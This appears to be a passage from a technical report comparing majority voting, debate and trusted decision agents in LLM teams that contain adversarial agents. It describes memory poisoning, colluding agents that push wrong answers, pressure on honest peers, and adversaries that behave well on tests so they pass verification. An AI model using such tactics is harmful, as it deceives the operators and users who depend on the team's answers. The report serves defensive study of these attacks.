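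These averages combine models that behaved very differently. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | 1 adversary | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1 | −5 | +1 | +6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −3 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +2 | +1 | +12 | +15 |
| Qwen3-30B | +4 | +5 | +11 | +20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −16 | −38 | −18 | −9 |

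Qwen2.5-Coder accounts for all the accuracy lost to debate when adversaries are a minority. When it is excluded, debate raises accuracy by 0.2 points with one or two adversaries and by 8.5 points with three or four. On GSM8K with two adversaries, its majority vote scored 96.9% without debate and 33.6% after it, which could hardly happen unless honest agents had abandoned correct answers. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, averaged 90.9% after debate with four adversaries, a score that a single honest agent can't produce unless adversaries switch to the right answer. Debate seems to help when adversaries are easier to persuade than honest agents, and to hurt when they are harder to persuade.

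Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern with misinformed agents. They compared three-agent debates with a vote among three independent answers, giving the false passage to the same number of agents in each. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral judgements it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better, although Llama-3.3-70B improved on only some tasks and did worse on WinoGrande. When uninformed agents faced disagreement, they were no more likely to adopt a misinformed agent's answer than any other dissenter's. But misinformed agents disagreed more often, which gave them more chances to win others over.

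A case study in *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a minority of adversarial agents can produce a wrong majority vote. Eight agents had to say whether light fixtures are a fixed asset in accounting, and the correct answer was yes. Attackers had planted false claims in the memories of three of them. The first vote was five to three for yes. After one round of messages, it was five to three for no, and it stayed there.

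Which agents could message each other probably explains why two honest agents switched and three did not. Of the two that switched, one received messages only from an adversary. The other received messages from an adversary and from the first, which was about to switch. Two of the three that did not switch received no messages from adversaries. Adversaries never made up more than 37.5% of the agents, but after one round 62.5% of the votes were wrong.

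In a second example, with more connections between the agents, five of the eight agents voted for the right answer at first, then one, then none. The one correct vote in the middle round came from an adversary, which also argued that the wrong answer was highly plausible. Both cases show that such reversals can happen, but Yan and colleagues chose them to demonstrate a defence, so they don't show how common reversals are. In their broader tests without a defence, the teams withstood the attack on 43% to 77% of tasks, depending on the task and the communication network.

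### A benchmark in which honest agents rarely switch

Honest agents were much harder to convert in *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Teams of five GPT-4o agents answered factual questions, with documents to search and one round of discussion. An orchestrator, which was a separate model call, then read the agents' final reports and chose the answer without a vote count. When three of the five agents colluded on a wrong answer, the attack success rate was 28.3%.

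That number is easy to misread as an error rate. Liu and colleagues ran every task twice, with and without the attack, and calculated

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks right without the attack and wrong with it}}{\text{tasks right without the attack}}.$$

The reported rate of 28.3% is consistent with 15 successful attacks on 53 tasks, from a set of 100. The metric excludes the other 47 or so, which had gone wrong without any attack, so the rate doesn't mean that the attacked team was right 71.7% of the time. Any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, whether or not it was the attacker's target. The agents' answers are partly random, so a few of the 15 might have changed on a second run with no attack.

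Adversaries succeeded more often when they coordinated, as they would in a vote where uncoordinated adversaries split the wrong votes, although no vote was taken here. Three colluders succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for three adversaries that each chose their own wrong answer and 5.7% for three that sent different answers to different teammates. The number of colluders mattered less than it would in a vote count, as one colluder succeeded 14.8% of the time and two succeeded 17.0% of the time. Three colluders succeeded far less often against newer models, with rates of 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

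In each of these GPT-4o set-ups, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one during discussion. Three colluders who keep to their target answer would still outvote two honest agents, so a majority vote would have gained little from this, and the orchestrator must often have sided with the minority.

Honest agents can also weaken their side without switching to the adversaries' answer. One question asked for the film with the highest worldwide box office, and the reference answer was *Avatar*. Both honest agents began with *Avatar*, but after reading three reports in favour of *Avengers: Endgame*, one called the matter inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The orchestrator returned *Endgame*, citing majority agreement. In a vote, an honest agent that becomes undecided takes a vote away from the correct answer without adding one to the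 wrong answer. With two adversaries out of five agents, one such change turns a three-to-two win into a tie.

### Where the arithmetic holds and where it fails

Llama-3.3-70B under the imperative wording is the best test of the predicted thresholds, because its adversaries almost always complied and the agents did not talk to each other. The arithmetic correctly predicts the main result, which is that the vote fails when three of the five agents are adversarial. Its average accuracy in that case was 0.8%, and no symmetric way of counting the labels could have raised that accuracy without making the vote unreliable when adversaries are a minority.

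When adversaries made up less than half the team, the vote lost less accuracy than in the running example. Two adversaries reduce accuracy from 0.942 to 0.512 in the example, but with Llama-3.3-70B it fell only from 91.6% to 87.1%. This is partly because the benchmarks are easier than the example. Honest teams answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and at an individual accuracy of 90% the large-team threshold is between 44% and 46%, above the 40% attack share. Easier benchmarks can't fully explain the difference, though. With two possible answers, all three honest agents must be right to outvote two adversaries, which happens only 73% of the time if each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent. Shared errors probably account for much of the remaining difference. On questions with more than two options, a single honest mistake may also produce a tie that the tie rule settles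 correctly.

The vote was less resistant to adversaries on harder tasks, as the formulas predict. Under the advisory wording, two adversaries lowered Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy by about 2 points on GSM8K, where its honest team scored 99.2%, and by about 15 points on Logic-7, where its honest team scored 69.5%.

The jury theorem also predicts that adding voters in the same proportions makes the leading answer more likely to win the vote, even if it is wrong. *The Consensus Trap* checked this by resampling saved answers from Llama-4-Scout, with 60% of them from adversaries under the imperative wording. Averaged over the six benchmarks, a single answer drawn at random was right 45.9% of the time, while a vote among 40 answers was right 27.0% of the time.

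Track-7 was the exception, with accuracy rising from 73.1% with one answer to 82.3% with 40. Most of the individual answers were correct, although only 40% came from honest agents. Even if every honest answer was right, the adversaries must have been right at least 55% of the time.

If those ballots had been independent and equally reliable on every question, a vote of 40 would have been right almost every time. The vote failed on nearly a fifth of the questions, presumably because most of the adversaries followed the instruction on those questions. With an attack share of 60%, the vote can therefore be right on some questions and wrong on others, even with the same model and the same instruction. The input to the formulas is the share of final ballots that go to the target on each question, which the number of compromised agents predicts only roughly.

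## A trusted decision agent and when to switch to it

An operator who fears an adversarial majority can choose one agent in advance and use its answer. If that agent answers in isolation, the result depends on whether it is honest, not on how many of its teammates are adversarial.

### Why naming one agent gets past the limit on counting

Suppose the operator names agent 1 as the decision agent. The limit that *The Consensus Trap* proves for symmetric rules doesn't apply, because this rule treats the agents unequally. When the ballots split three to two, the team's answer is the one agent 1 voted for, even if only two agents chose it.

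The label swap used to prove that limit also shows the trade-off in escaping it. The proof assumes that honest agents always report the correct answer and adversarial agents always report the target. A team of five has $2^5 = 32$ possible line-ups of honest and adversarial agents, and each line-up has an opposite in which every agent's role is reversed. The two produce the same ballots with the labels swapped, so a deterministic rule that uses only the ballots and treats the answers symmetrically can be right in at most one of them, and therefore in at most 16 of the 32.

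If honest agents are always accurate, the majority vote is right in the 16 line-ups with at most two adversaries, and following agent 1 is right in the 16 line-ups where agent 1 is honest. Since the counts are equal, an operator should prefer agent 1 only if the probability that it is honest is higher than the probability that at least three of the five agents are honest.

### The running example with an isolated decision agent

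In the running example, an isolated decision agent that the operator knows to be honest has an accuracy of 0.8, no matter how many of its four teammates are adversarial. If the operator instead picks the agent at random from a team with $f$ adversaries, the agent is honest with probability $1 - f/5$, and the accuracy is $0.8(1 - f/5)$.

Most operators will know something about the agent without being certain. Let $t$ be the probability that it is honest, given the number of adversaries in the team, and suppose that it is always wrong otherwise. Its accuracy is then $0.8t$, or $qt$ for an agent that is right with probability $q$ when honest. It does better than a vote with accuracy $P_f$ when

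$$t > \frac{P_f}{q}.$$

| Adversarial agents | Majority vote | Agent known to be honest | Agent picked at random | Trust $t$ needed to beat the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.942 | 0.80 | 0.80 | impossible |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.80 | 0.64 | impossible |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.80 | 0.48 | above 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | above 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | above 0 |

With one adversary, the vote is slightly more accurate than a single agent known to be honest. With two, a randomly chosen agent is honest 60% of the time and does slightly worse than the vote, so fairly weak evidence that an agent is honest is enough to make it the better choice. With three or four, a randomly chosen agent does better than the vote, but only because the vote is never right.

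A more accurate decision agent changes these limits. An outside model that is right 90% of the time beats the majority vote of a team with one adversary if $t$ exceeds 0.91. To beat the vote of a team with no adversaries, it would need an accuracy above 94.2%.

When adversaries sometimes disobey, the decision agent needs more trust to match the vote's accuracy. At compliance $c$, its accuracy is $0.8\,[1-(1-t)c]$, because an adversarial decision agent sometimes answers honestly. At 50% compliance, the trust needed to match the vote is 0.93 with two adversaries and 0.54 with three. A random pick from a team with three adversaries has a trust of only 0.4, so it is now less accurate than the vote.

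### What the measured votes imply

The running example probably exaggerates what an operator loses by ignoring four honest teammates. The loss there is 14 points because the agents err independently and can correct one another. Zhao and colleagues compared a plurality vote among ten agents with the ballot of one agent picked at random, using eight models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with no adversaries. The vote led by an average of 1.6 points across the 24 combinations. Its largest lead was 6.9 points, for GPT-4 on MMLU, and it was very slightly behind in two cases. Choi and colleagues found larger gaps, of 5 and 10 points, with their two small models.

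The vote also held up better against two adversaries in *The Consensus Trap* than it does in the running example. Suppose that a single honest agent is right 89.8% of the time, which was the average accuracy of the vote in all-honest teams in the runs with the imperative wording. This assumption favors the single agent, since it gives one agent the accuracy of five. The agent would still need a trust of about 0.96 to beat the vote with two adversaries (86.1%), but only about 0.14 with three (13.0%). In those experiments, then, the case for a designated agent starts at three adversaries out of five and is very strong from that point on.

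### A switch at one half

Switching from the vote to the decision agent only when adversaries become a majority is not always best. In the running example, the vote scores 0.512 with two adversaries in a team of five, while a decision agent known to be honest would score 0.8. The crossover share, the first attack share at which that agent does better than the vote, is 40% in this example. If the honest agents' errors always coincide, the vote still scores 0.8 with up to two adversaries, and waiting for an adversarial majority loses nothing. The measured votes are closer to this second case.

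The larger difficulty is that switching at the right point requires knowing what share of the agents are adversarial. An experimenter sets that share and can apply the right rule to each condition. Changing rules between conditions also creates a jump in the plotted accuracy that neither rule would produce alone. An operator usually has only the agents' answers, and a three-to-two split can come from either two adversaries or three, two cases that call for opposite decisions.

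Honest agents' mistakes also make it harder to tell from the vote whether adversaries are the majority. In the running example, a three-to-two split occurs in 26% of votes with no adversaries, 56% with one, 90% with two and 64% with three. A close vote is therefore weak evidence of an adversarial majority, and is more likely with two adversaries than with three. A lopsided vote can also come from an adversarial majority. With three adversaries, at least one of the two honest agents errs 36% of the time, and the wrong answer then wins by four to one or five to nothing.

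Watching the agents over many questions may reveal that three agents nearly always agree with one another and two others do the same, but not which group is honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows this for people who rate items online. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, dishonest raters can copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but attach the scores to the wrong items, and no analysis of the ratings can then tell the groups apart. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about datasets. When half the data is fake, the fake half may look exactly like the real half except that it is centred on a different value.

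### Evidence that could justify a switch

Both papers resolve the tie with a small amount of outside information. Steinhardt and colleagues note that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable and they broadly agree, they form one large cluster, and there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size. The manager personally rates a few items, a number that doesn't grow with the number of raters, and keeps the cluster that matches. Charikar and colleagues likewise estimate that the number of verified data points needed to choose among $m$ candidate answers grows only with $\log m$, because each wrong candidate's chance of matching all the verified points shrinks exponentially as points are added.

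These guarantees assume many raters or data points and independent errors among the reliable ones, so they don't apply directly to five agents on one model. The same logic still applies when two groups of agents keep disagreeing on two-option questions. One group is right each time, and a handful of verified answers may show which. However, verification can only help choose among the available candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that when earlier methods produced an inaccurate list of candidates, the final choice was inaccurate too.

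**Past accuracy.** Suppose that three of the five agents are adversarial and comply half the time, so they are right on 40% of questions while honest agents are right on 80%. Before any testing, a given agent is honest with probability 0.4. The operator then gives it ten questions with known answers, and it gets eight right. This multiplies the odds of honesty by

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.6}\right)^{2} = \frac{256}{9} \approx 28,$$

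which takes them from 2:3 to about 19:1, a trust of 0.95. Ten questions are enough, but only if an adversary behaves the same way on the test as it does afterwards. If it answers test questions as an honest agent would, the multiplier is 1 and the trust stays at 0.4.

Adversaries don't need to be clever to pass such a test. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes how a malicious document can enter an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and change its behaviour weeks later. Such an agent has a clean record until the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues prefer to check real work after everyone has submitted it, so an adversary can't know in advance which items the manager will check. But an adversary that attacks only one important question will probably escape a small random check.

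An agent's track record is also only as reliable as the model that marks its answers. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) scored each agent's credibility from its past contributions, in teams where three of the five agents were adversaries. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, marked the answers. When they replaced it with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, the accuracy of their best-performing team on school mathematics fell by 54%.

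An operator can run the decision agent on a model and prompt it chooses, give the agent only the user's question, and withhold web pages, shared memory and messages from other agents. This removes many of the routes by which an attacker could reach the agent. It also prevents the agent from conforming to its peers, as the representative agents of Ko and colleagues often did once most of their peers were adversarial. Isolation raises $t$ directly, so the operator can justify trusting the agent without first working out the attack share. However, it doesn't help if the model contains a backdoor, and it is impractical for tasks that require outside documents.

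**Checkable answers.** Some answers, such as a program that must pass a set of tests or a proof that a computer can verify, are much easier to check than to find. With a perfect check, the operator doesn't need to choose between voting and trusting one agent, and can instead test all five answers and return any that passes. The team then succeeds if at least one honest agent is right. The probability of this is $1 - 0.2^{5-f}$, or 0.96 with three adversaries and 0.80 with four, which is at least as good as a decision agent known to be honest. An imperfect check is less useful because adversaries can aim for wrong answers that pass it.

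### Choosing a rule when the attack share is unknown

Without such a check, the operator has to weigh the possible attack shares by how likely they are. Consider two settings for the running example. In the quiet one, the team has zero, one, two or three adversaries with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. In the hostile one, the probabilities are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The vote's expected accuracy in the quiet setting is

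$$0.70(0.942) + 0.20(0.819) + 0.05(0.512) + 0.05(0) \approx 0.85,$$

and the same sum for the hostile setting gives about 0.64. A decision agent that is honest with an overall probability of 0.95 scores $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$ in both. The vote is therefore better by 9 points in the quiet setting and worse by 12 in the hostile one. An operator who can't tell which setting applies should choose the agent if the hostile one is at least 43% likely.

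The choice between the vote and the agent depends mostly on the chance of an adversarial majority. If the relative odds of zero, one and two adversaries stay as they are in the quiet setting, the agent does better than the vote once the chance of three adversaries reaches about 15%.

An operator who estimates the risk for each agent separately and multiplies may greatly underestimate that chance. The quiet setting has 0.45 adversaries on average, or 9% of the team. If each agent were independently adversarial with probability 9%, three or more would be adversarial only 0.6% of the time, instead of 5%. But agents are often compromised together. Chu describes attacks that spread from a single agent to a whole network because the agents trust one another's messages. A poisoned document that all five agents read could also compromise them all at once.

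The next table adds rules that switch between the vote and the trusted agent. How well these rules work depends on when the agent is likely to be adversarial. The decision agent belongs to the team, so it is certainly honest when there are no adversaries, and the entire 5% risk falls on the remaining cases. An agent that seems 95% trustworthy overall may therefore be much less trustworthy in the cases where the operator needs it. If the risk is proportional to the number of adversaries, then with one, two and three adversaries the agent is honest with probability 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67 in the quiet setting, and 0.96, 0.92 and 0.88 in the hostile setting.

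| Rule | Quiet setting | Hostile setting |
|---|---|---|
| Always vote | 0.849 | 0.643 |
| Always use an agent picked at random | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| Always use the trusted agent | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Use the trusted agent only when the vote is 3–2 | 0.818 | 0.761 |
| Use the trusted agent from three adversaries up, with the number known | 0.876 | 0.783 |
| Use the trusted agent from two adversaries up, with the number known | 0.881 | 0.827 |

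A close vote is a poor signal for switching to the trusted agent. In the quiet setting, where most close votes come from honest mistakes, switching after a close vote is 3 points less accurate than always voting. In the hostile setting, it is no better than always using the trusted agent. Knowing the number of adversaries would raise accuracy over the best fixed rule by 3 points in the quiet setting and 7 in the hostile one. Those gains are roughly the most accuracy an operator should give up to detect adversaries.

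All of these figures weight all wrong answers equally. An operator who mainly wants to avoid a particular attacker's target might accept a lower average to make that outcome less likely.

### Objections to relying on one agent

The usual objection to a designated agent is that it is a single point of failure. Zhao and colleagues tested this by gradually replacing ten working agents with unreliable ones that voted at random. The decision agent's accuracy collapsed first, while most voting rules held up until about four of the ten agents were unreliable. The researchers attribute the collapse to the system's dependence on one agent, but their decision agent also read the ballots. In a separate test, giving a working GPT-3.5 decision agent random ballots cut its MMLU accuracy from 64.7% to 36.9%. The collapse may therefore have been due more to the ballots than to a fault in the agent itself.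 If so, an agent isolated from the ballots would have avoided it.

The objection still holds in principle, since one bad choice ruins every answer. But removing the central agent doesn't necessarily make a system more robust. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws and Lazou, 2026) studied agents that divide a task and pass the pieces along without a central agent, and found that a single malicious agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.5 points in teams with a higher-level agent, 10.5 points in flat teams and 23.7 points in chains. The paper attributes the smaller drop in the first group to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of the same answer. That benefit depends on most of the versions being sound, so the result is weak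 evidence about teams with an adversarial majority.

A more serious worry is that an attacker who knows which agent decides will target that one. The attacker then needs to compromise only one agent, whereas swinging a vote of five takes three, or two if an honest agent errs. Suppose an attacker tries to compromise all five agents and succeeds with each independently with probability $r$. Each ballot is then right with probability $0.8(1-r)$. At $r = 0.1$, the vote is right with probability 0.86, which is better than even a fully protected decision agent can do, at 0.8. At $r = 0.3$, the vote's accuracy falls to 0.61, and the decision agent does better if the operator can get its risk of compromise below about 24%. Once $r$ passes 0.375, even an unprotected decision agent, with the same risk $r$ as the others, is more accurate than the vote.

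Protecting one agent well usually takes less work than protecting five, so this comparison may favour the designated agent when attacks are common. However, an attacker who concentrates on one agent may succeed more often than one who spreads the effort across several. The operator could hide which agent will decide by drawing it at random after all the agents have answered, but that would bring back the low scores of a random pick. Drawing from two or three well-protected agents would be a reasonable compromise.

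An attacker can sometimes control the answer without compromising the decision agent. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) shows that malicious team members can get an honest manager agent to produce an answer of their choosing by submitting carefully written work. In the paper's defence, the manager keeps the response that agrees best with a large enough subset of the others. The guarantee requires malicious agents to be a minority, so a decision agent protected this way again depends on how many agents are malicious.

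Jo and Park (2025) raise another objection in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, this time to systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on whether to accept it. If the leader is malicious and the others reject its proposal, the team has to start again with a new leader, which is slow when every round involves several model calls. If the leader is honest but weak, the others can accept its answer even though better ones exist. In their example with seven agents, the leader's answer is the fourth best, but it passes with four votes because the leader and the three agents with worse answers support it.

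DecentLLMs has no leader. Worker agents answer in parallel, and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, which a minority of extreme scores can't move far. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Leader-based systems got 64 right when accepting an answer required two thirds of the votes and 50 when it required a majority.

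The comparison is less damaging to leaders than it looks. Jo and Park assumed the quality of the leader's proposals instead of measuring it. They assumed that the leader's answer ranked about a third of the way down the list in one case and halfway down in the other, roughly the worst answer that could still pass. The workers ranged from 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, so a middling answer was often a bad one. An operator who designates an agent would presumably pick the strongest model available. Jo and Park also measured delays in the worst case, with one malicious leader after another.

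The weak-answer objection does apply to an isolated decision agent, arguably more strongly, because no other agent can reject its answer. In the running example, the agent is wrong 20% of the time even when four honest teammates all have the right answer. The accuracy formulas already include this loss from ignoring teammates.

DecentLLMs also can't replace a trusted agent when most of the team is adversarial, because it assumes an honest majority among both workers and evaluators. In one test with eight honest evaluators, it kept choosing an honest worker's answer with up to six malicious evaluators. With seven, it chose a malicious worker's answer, even though a bare majority of evaluators were still honest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) agrees that replacing leaders is resource-intensive, but calls the scoring in DecentLLMs brittle when evaluators' scores vary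 widely. Replacing leaders fails against an adversarial majority too, because enough other agents would be malicious to accept a malicious leader's proposal.

The hardest objection to relying on one trusted agent is that the rest of the team then seems pointless. This is true if the decision agent is isolated. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that even a competent second opinion can add nothing. When two independent experts are both better than chance on a two-option question, no way of combining their votes is more accurate than always following the better expert. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede a similar point about their own system, where a judge accurate enough to mark the agents' answers might do better by answering the questions itself.

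*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a team with a single agent by dividing the team's error rate by the single agent's, so a ratio above 1 means the team makes things worse. For the vote in the running example, the ratio is 0.29 with no adversaries, 0.90 with one, 2.4 with two and 5 with three. An operator who is confident of facing at most one adversary would therefore do better to let the team vote. If the operator expects two or more and has an agent they can trust, it would be better to rely on that agent alone.

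Teams can also be useful for reasons other than error correction. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a Google Research evaluation of 180 agent configurations in which teams improved performance by up to 80.9% on tasks that agents could do in parallel, and reduced it by 39–70% on tasks that required sequential reasoning. When the work can be divided, a trusted agent may be too slow or expensive to do all of it, but it could still check a sample of the results, which is the role that Steinhardt and colleagues give to their manager.

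## How a decision agent performs when it reads adversarial peers

An isolated decision agent keeps its accuracy (0.8 in the running example) however many of its teammates are adversarial, but it also ignores everything the honest ones know. An exposed agent reads all their messages, so it could learn from the good arguments and dismiss the bad ones. In most experiments so far, it does this well when adversaries are a small minority and badly when they are a majority.

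### One representative and five peers

In the most complete test, by Ko and colleagues, an honest representative has five peers, of which zero to five are adversaries. Each peer gives a one-sentence reason with its answer, and the adversaries all argue for the same wrong option. The representative and its peers run on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with six models.

The experiments used three benchmarks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes with three-option questions about short passages. Half of the questions can be answered from the passage, and the right answer to the rest is "unknown". MMLU-Pro questions have ten options each. MetaTool questions are about whether a request needs an external tool and, if so, which of ten tools to use.

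The table gives the representative's accuracy in percent on the first two benchmarks, averaged over all questions. "Alone" means the same model answered without peers, as an isolated decision agent.

| Model | Alone | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BBQ** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 75 | 63 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93 | 94 | 92 | 84 | 69 | 48 | 19 |
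| Gemma3 12B | 96 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 76 | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 77 | 46 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 97 | 97 | 96 | 79 | 49 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 73 | 57 | 49 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39 | 39 | 39 | 36 | 30 | 25 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46 | 47 | 47 | 45 | 31 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma3 12B | 41 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 23 | 11 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44 | 46 | 47 | 44 | 39 | 29 | 15 |
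| GPT-4o | 56 | 61 | 59 | 57 | 49 | 36 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55 | 58 | 57 | 54 | 39 | 27 | 20 |

Most models lost little accuracy when one or two of their five peers were adversarial, and much more when three were. Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% in every category of both benchmarks when all five were adversarial. Qwen2.5 7B declined earlier and more gradually than the larger models, and in the end it kept more of its accuracy than most of them did.

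Working alone, the six models averaged 94% accuracy on BBQ and 47% on MMLU-Pro, so BBQ was much easier for them. With adversarial peers, the decision agent kept almost the same share of its solo accuracy on both benchmarks: about 96% with two adversarial peers, 77% with three, 53% with four and 31% with five. On average, how often the agent gives in seems to depend more on how many peers disagree with it than on how hard the question is. Individual models varied a lot when all five peers were adversarial.

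Reading honest peers brought only small gains. With no adversaries, the representative beat the solo agent by less than half a point on BBQ and by about two points on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o gained the most (five points). The gains were probably small because the peers ran on the same model and wrote only one sentence each. On MMLU-Pro, the representative's average score was still slightly above the solo agent's with one adversary and slightly below it with two. A team like this one therefore gains a little from letting the representative read its peers if at most one peer in five is adversarial, but can lose a great deal if most are.

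Ko and colleagues did not test a majority vote. But their adversaries shared a target, so a vote among the five peers would always have been wrong once three adversaries complied. If the honest agent of the running example lost accuracy at the same rate as these representatives, it would score about 0.62 with three adversarial peers, 0.42 with four and 0.25 with five, while the peers' vote would score zero each time. On these assumptions, an exposed agent loses much, but not all, of the isolated agent's advantage over the vote.

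The instructions may have made the representative rely on its peers more than it needed to. Its prompt told it to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasons. Except in one test with a reasoning model, it could not work through the question before answering. An agent told to solve the problem first and treat its peers as fallible might do better.

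### What makes adversarial peers persuasive

More capable adversaries reduced accuracy more. With a Qwen2.5 7B representative and three adversaries, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 29.9% when the adversaries were 7B models and 22.6% when they were 14B models. With a 14B representative, it was 37.4% with 7B adversaries and 31.3% with 14B adversaries.

The strongest model did not always do the most damage as an adversary. On MMLU-Pro, both Qwen representatives were more accurate against GPT-4o adversaries than against Qwen2.5 14B adversaries, and Gemma3 12B did worse against copies of itself (23.1%) than against GPT-4o (27.9%). Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by arguments from their own family. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have followed the instruction to mislead less often, which would produce the same pattern. If the family effect is real, running the decision agent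 on a different model from the rest of the team would give some protection.

The most extreme case came from MetaTool's two-option question about whether a request needs a tool, where random guessing would score about 50%. Qwen2.5 14B was right 56% of the time alone, 39% with three 7B adversaries and 9% with three 14B adversaries.

Ko and colleagues also tested the representative with a single adversary, whose argument they lengthened from one sentence to three paragraphs (from roughly 50 words to 250 with the 14B model). The honest peers still wrote one sentence each. On BBQ questions that the passage answers, the longer argument lowered the 14B representative's accuracy by 9 to 10 points and the 7B representative's by about 3. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by at most 2 points.

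The paper argues that one peer with a long argument can do as much harm as additional adversaries. This roughly holds for the 7B model, where adding a second adversary with a short argument also lowered the score by about 3 points on the same questions. For the 14B model, a second adversary lowered the score by 16 to 18 points, and the long argument lowered it by a little over half as much. A longer argument also contains more claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

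In tests with three adversaries, the researchers compared neutral arguments with ones that appealed to expertise, logic or emotion. None of the three appeals lowered the 7B representative's accuracy more than neutral arguments did, and some slightly weakened the attack. The 14B representative was more susceptible. Appeals to expertise and logic lowered its accuracy in every MMLU-Pro category. All three appeals lowered it by up to 7 points on BBQ's unsettled questions but had no effect on the settled ones.

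When all five of its peers were adversarial, the decision agent did better if the passage in the question contained the answer. On BBQ's questions about race, GPT-4o mini was right 54% of the time when the passage gave enough information to answer and 3% of the time when it didn't. But that information did not reliably protect an agent when only a minority of its peers were adversarial. With two adversaries, Qwen2.5 14B scored 73% on the race questions that gave enough information and 96% on those that didn't.

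This may be partly because, on some settled questions, the adversaries argued for "can't be determined", a cautious answer that a model may accept too easily. In one example, a witness says that a man started a fight by throwing a bottle at a bartender. Three adversarial peers argued that nobody could know who started it, and the representative agreed. When asked for its reasons, which the main experiment didn't require, it cited "the majority of the responses".

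Ko and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons before answering would better resist GPT-4o adversaries, using OpenAI's o4-mini as the representative. The table compares its results with those of GPT-4o as the representative on BBQ's questions about race, in percent.

| Representative | Passage settles the question? | 2 adversaries | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 97.5 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
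| o4-mini | yes | 98.8 | 88.4 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | no | 98.7 | 88.2 | 23.7 |
| o4-mini | no | 98.6 | 66.8 | 27.8 |

The paper fairly concludes that reasoning does not fully protect a model from peer pressure, but the table suggests that it helps when the passage contains the answer. In those cases, o4-mini lost about half as much accuracy to three adversaries as GPT-4o did, but it lost about three times as much as GPT-4o when the right answer was that nobody could know. Perhaps a model that reasons is better at checking a claim against a text but worse at rejecting a plausible story that no text contradicts. All of these models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may resist peer pressure better than these figures suggest.

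### Why a vote sometimes beats an honest agent

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two rules in teams of two honest and three adversarial agents that exchanged messages and could revise their answers. Their single-agent baseline was the answer that one of the two honest agents, picked at random, gave after the exchange. This report would call that agent an exposed decision agent. The operator knew it was honest, so this should have been the best case for relying on one agent.

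Majority voting often did better than a single decision agent. It came second only to the researchers' own credibility scoring on 100 MMLU questions about high-school mathematics and statistics, and first on GSM8K's school word problems. Both results seem to contradict the arithmetic, since three adversaries should always outvote two honest agents.

The explanation is that some of the adversaries switched to the correct answer during the exchange, as recorded in the logs. Ebrahimi and colleagues give two possible reasons: an adversary may switch to avoid detection after misleading others, or the honest agents may persuade it. Persuasion seems more likely here, because the adversaries were small models that had only been told to introduce subtle errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues also note that these adversaries became easier to influence after several rounds, and that real attackers might not.

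Persuasion would have to be very effective to explain the result by itself. In the running example, where there are two possible answers, the vote of two honest agents and three adversaries is as accurate as a single honest agent only if each adversary ends up right about 58% of the time. If the exchange has already lowered the honest agents' accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6, each adversary must still be right 52% of the time.

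Majority voting may also have benefited from wrong answers splitting the vote. A word problem has many possible wrong answers, and the description of the attack includes no common target for the adversaries. If no two wrong answers match, two agents with the right answer are enough to win. Each adversary then has to be right only about 20% of the time for the vote to match an honest agent with an accuracy of 0.8. This would also fit with voting ranking first on GSM8K, where answers are open-ended.

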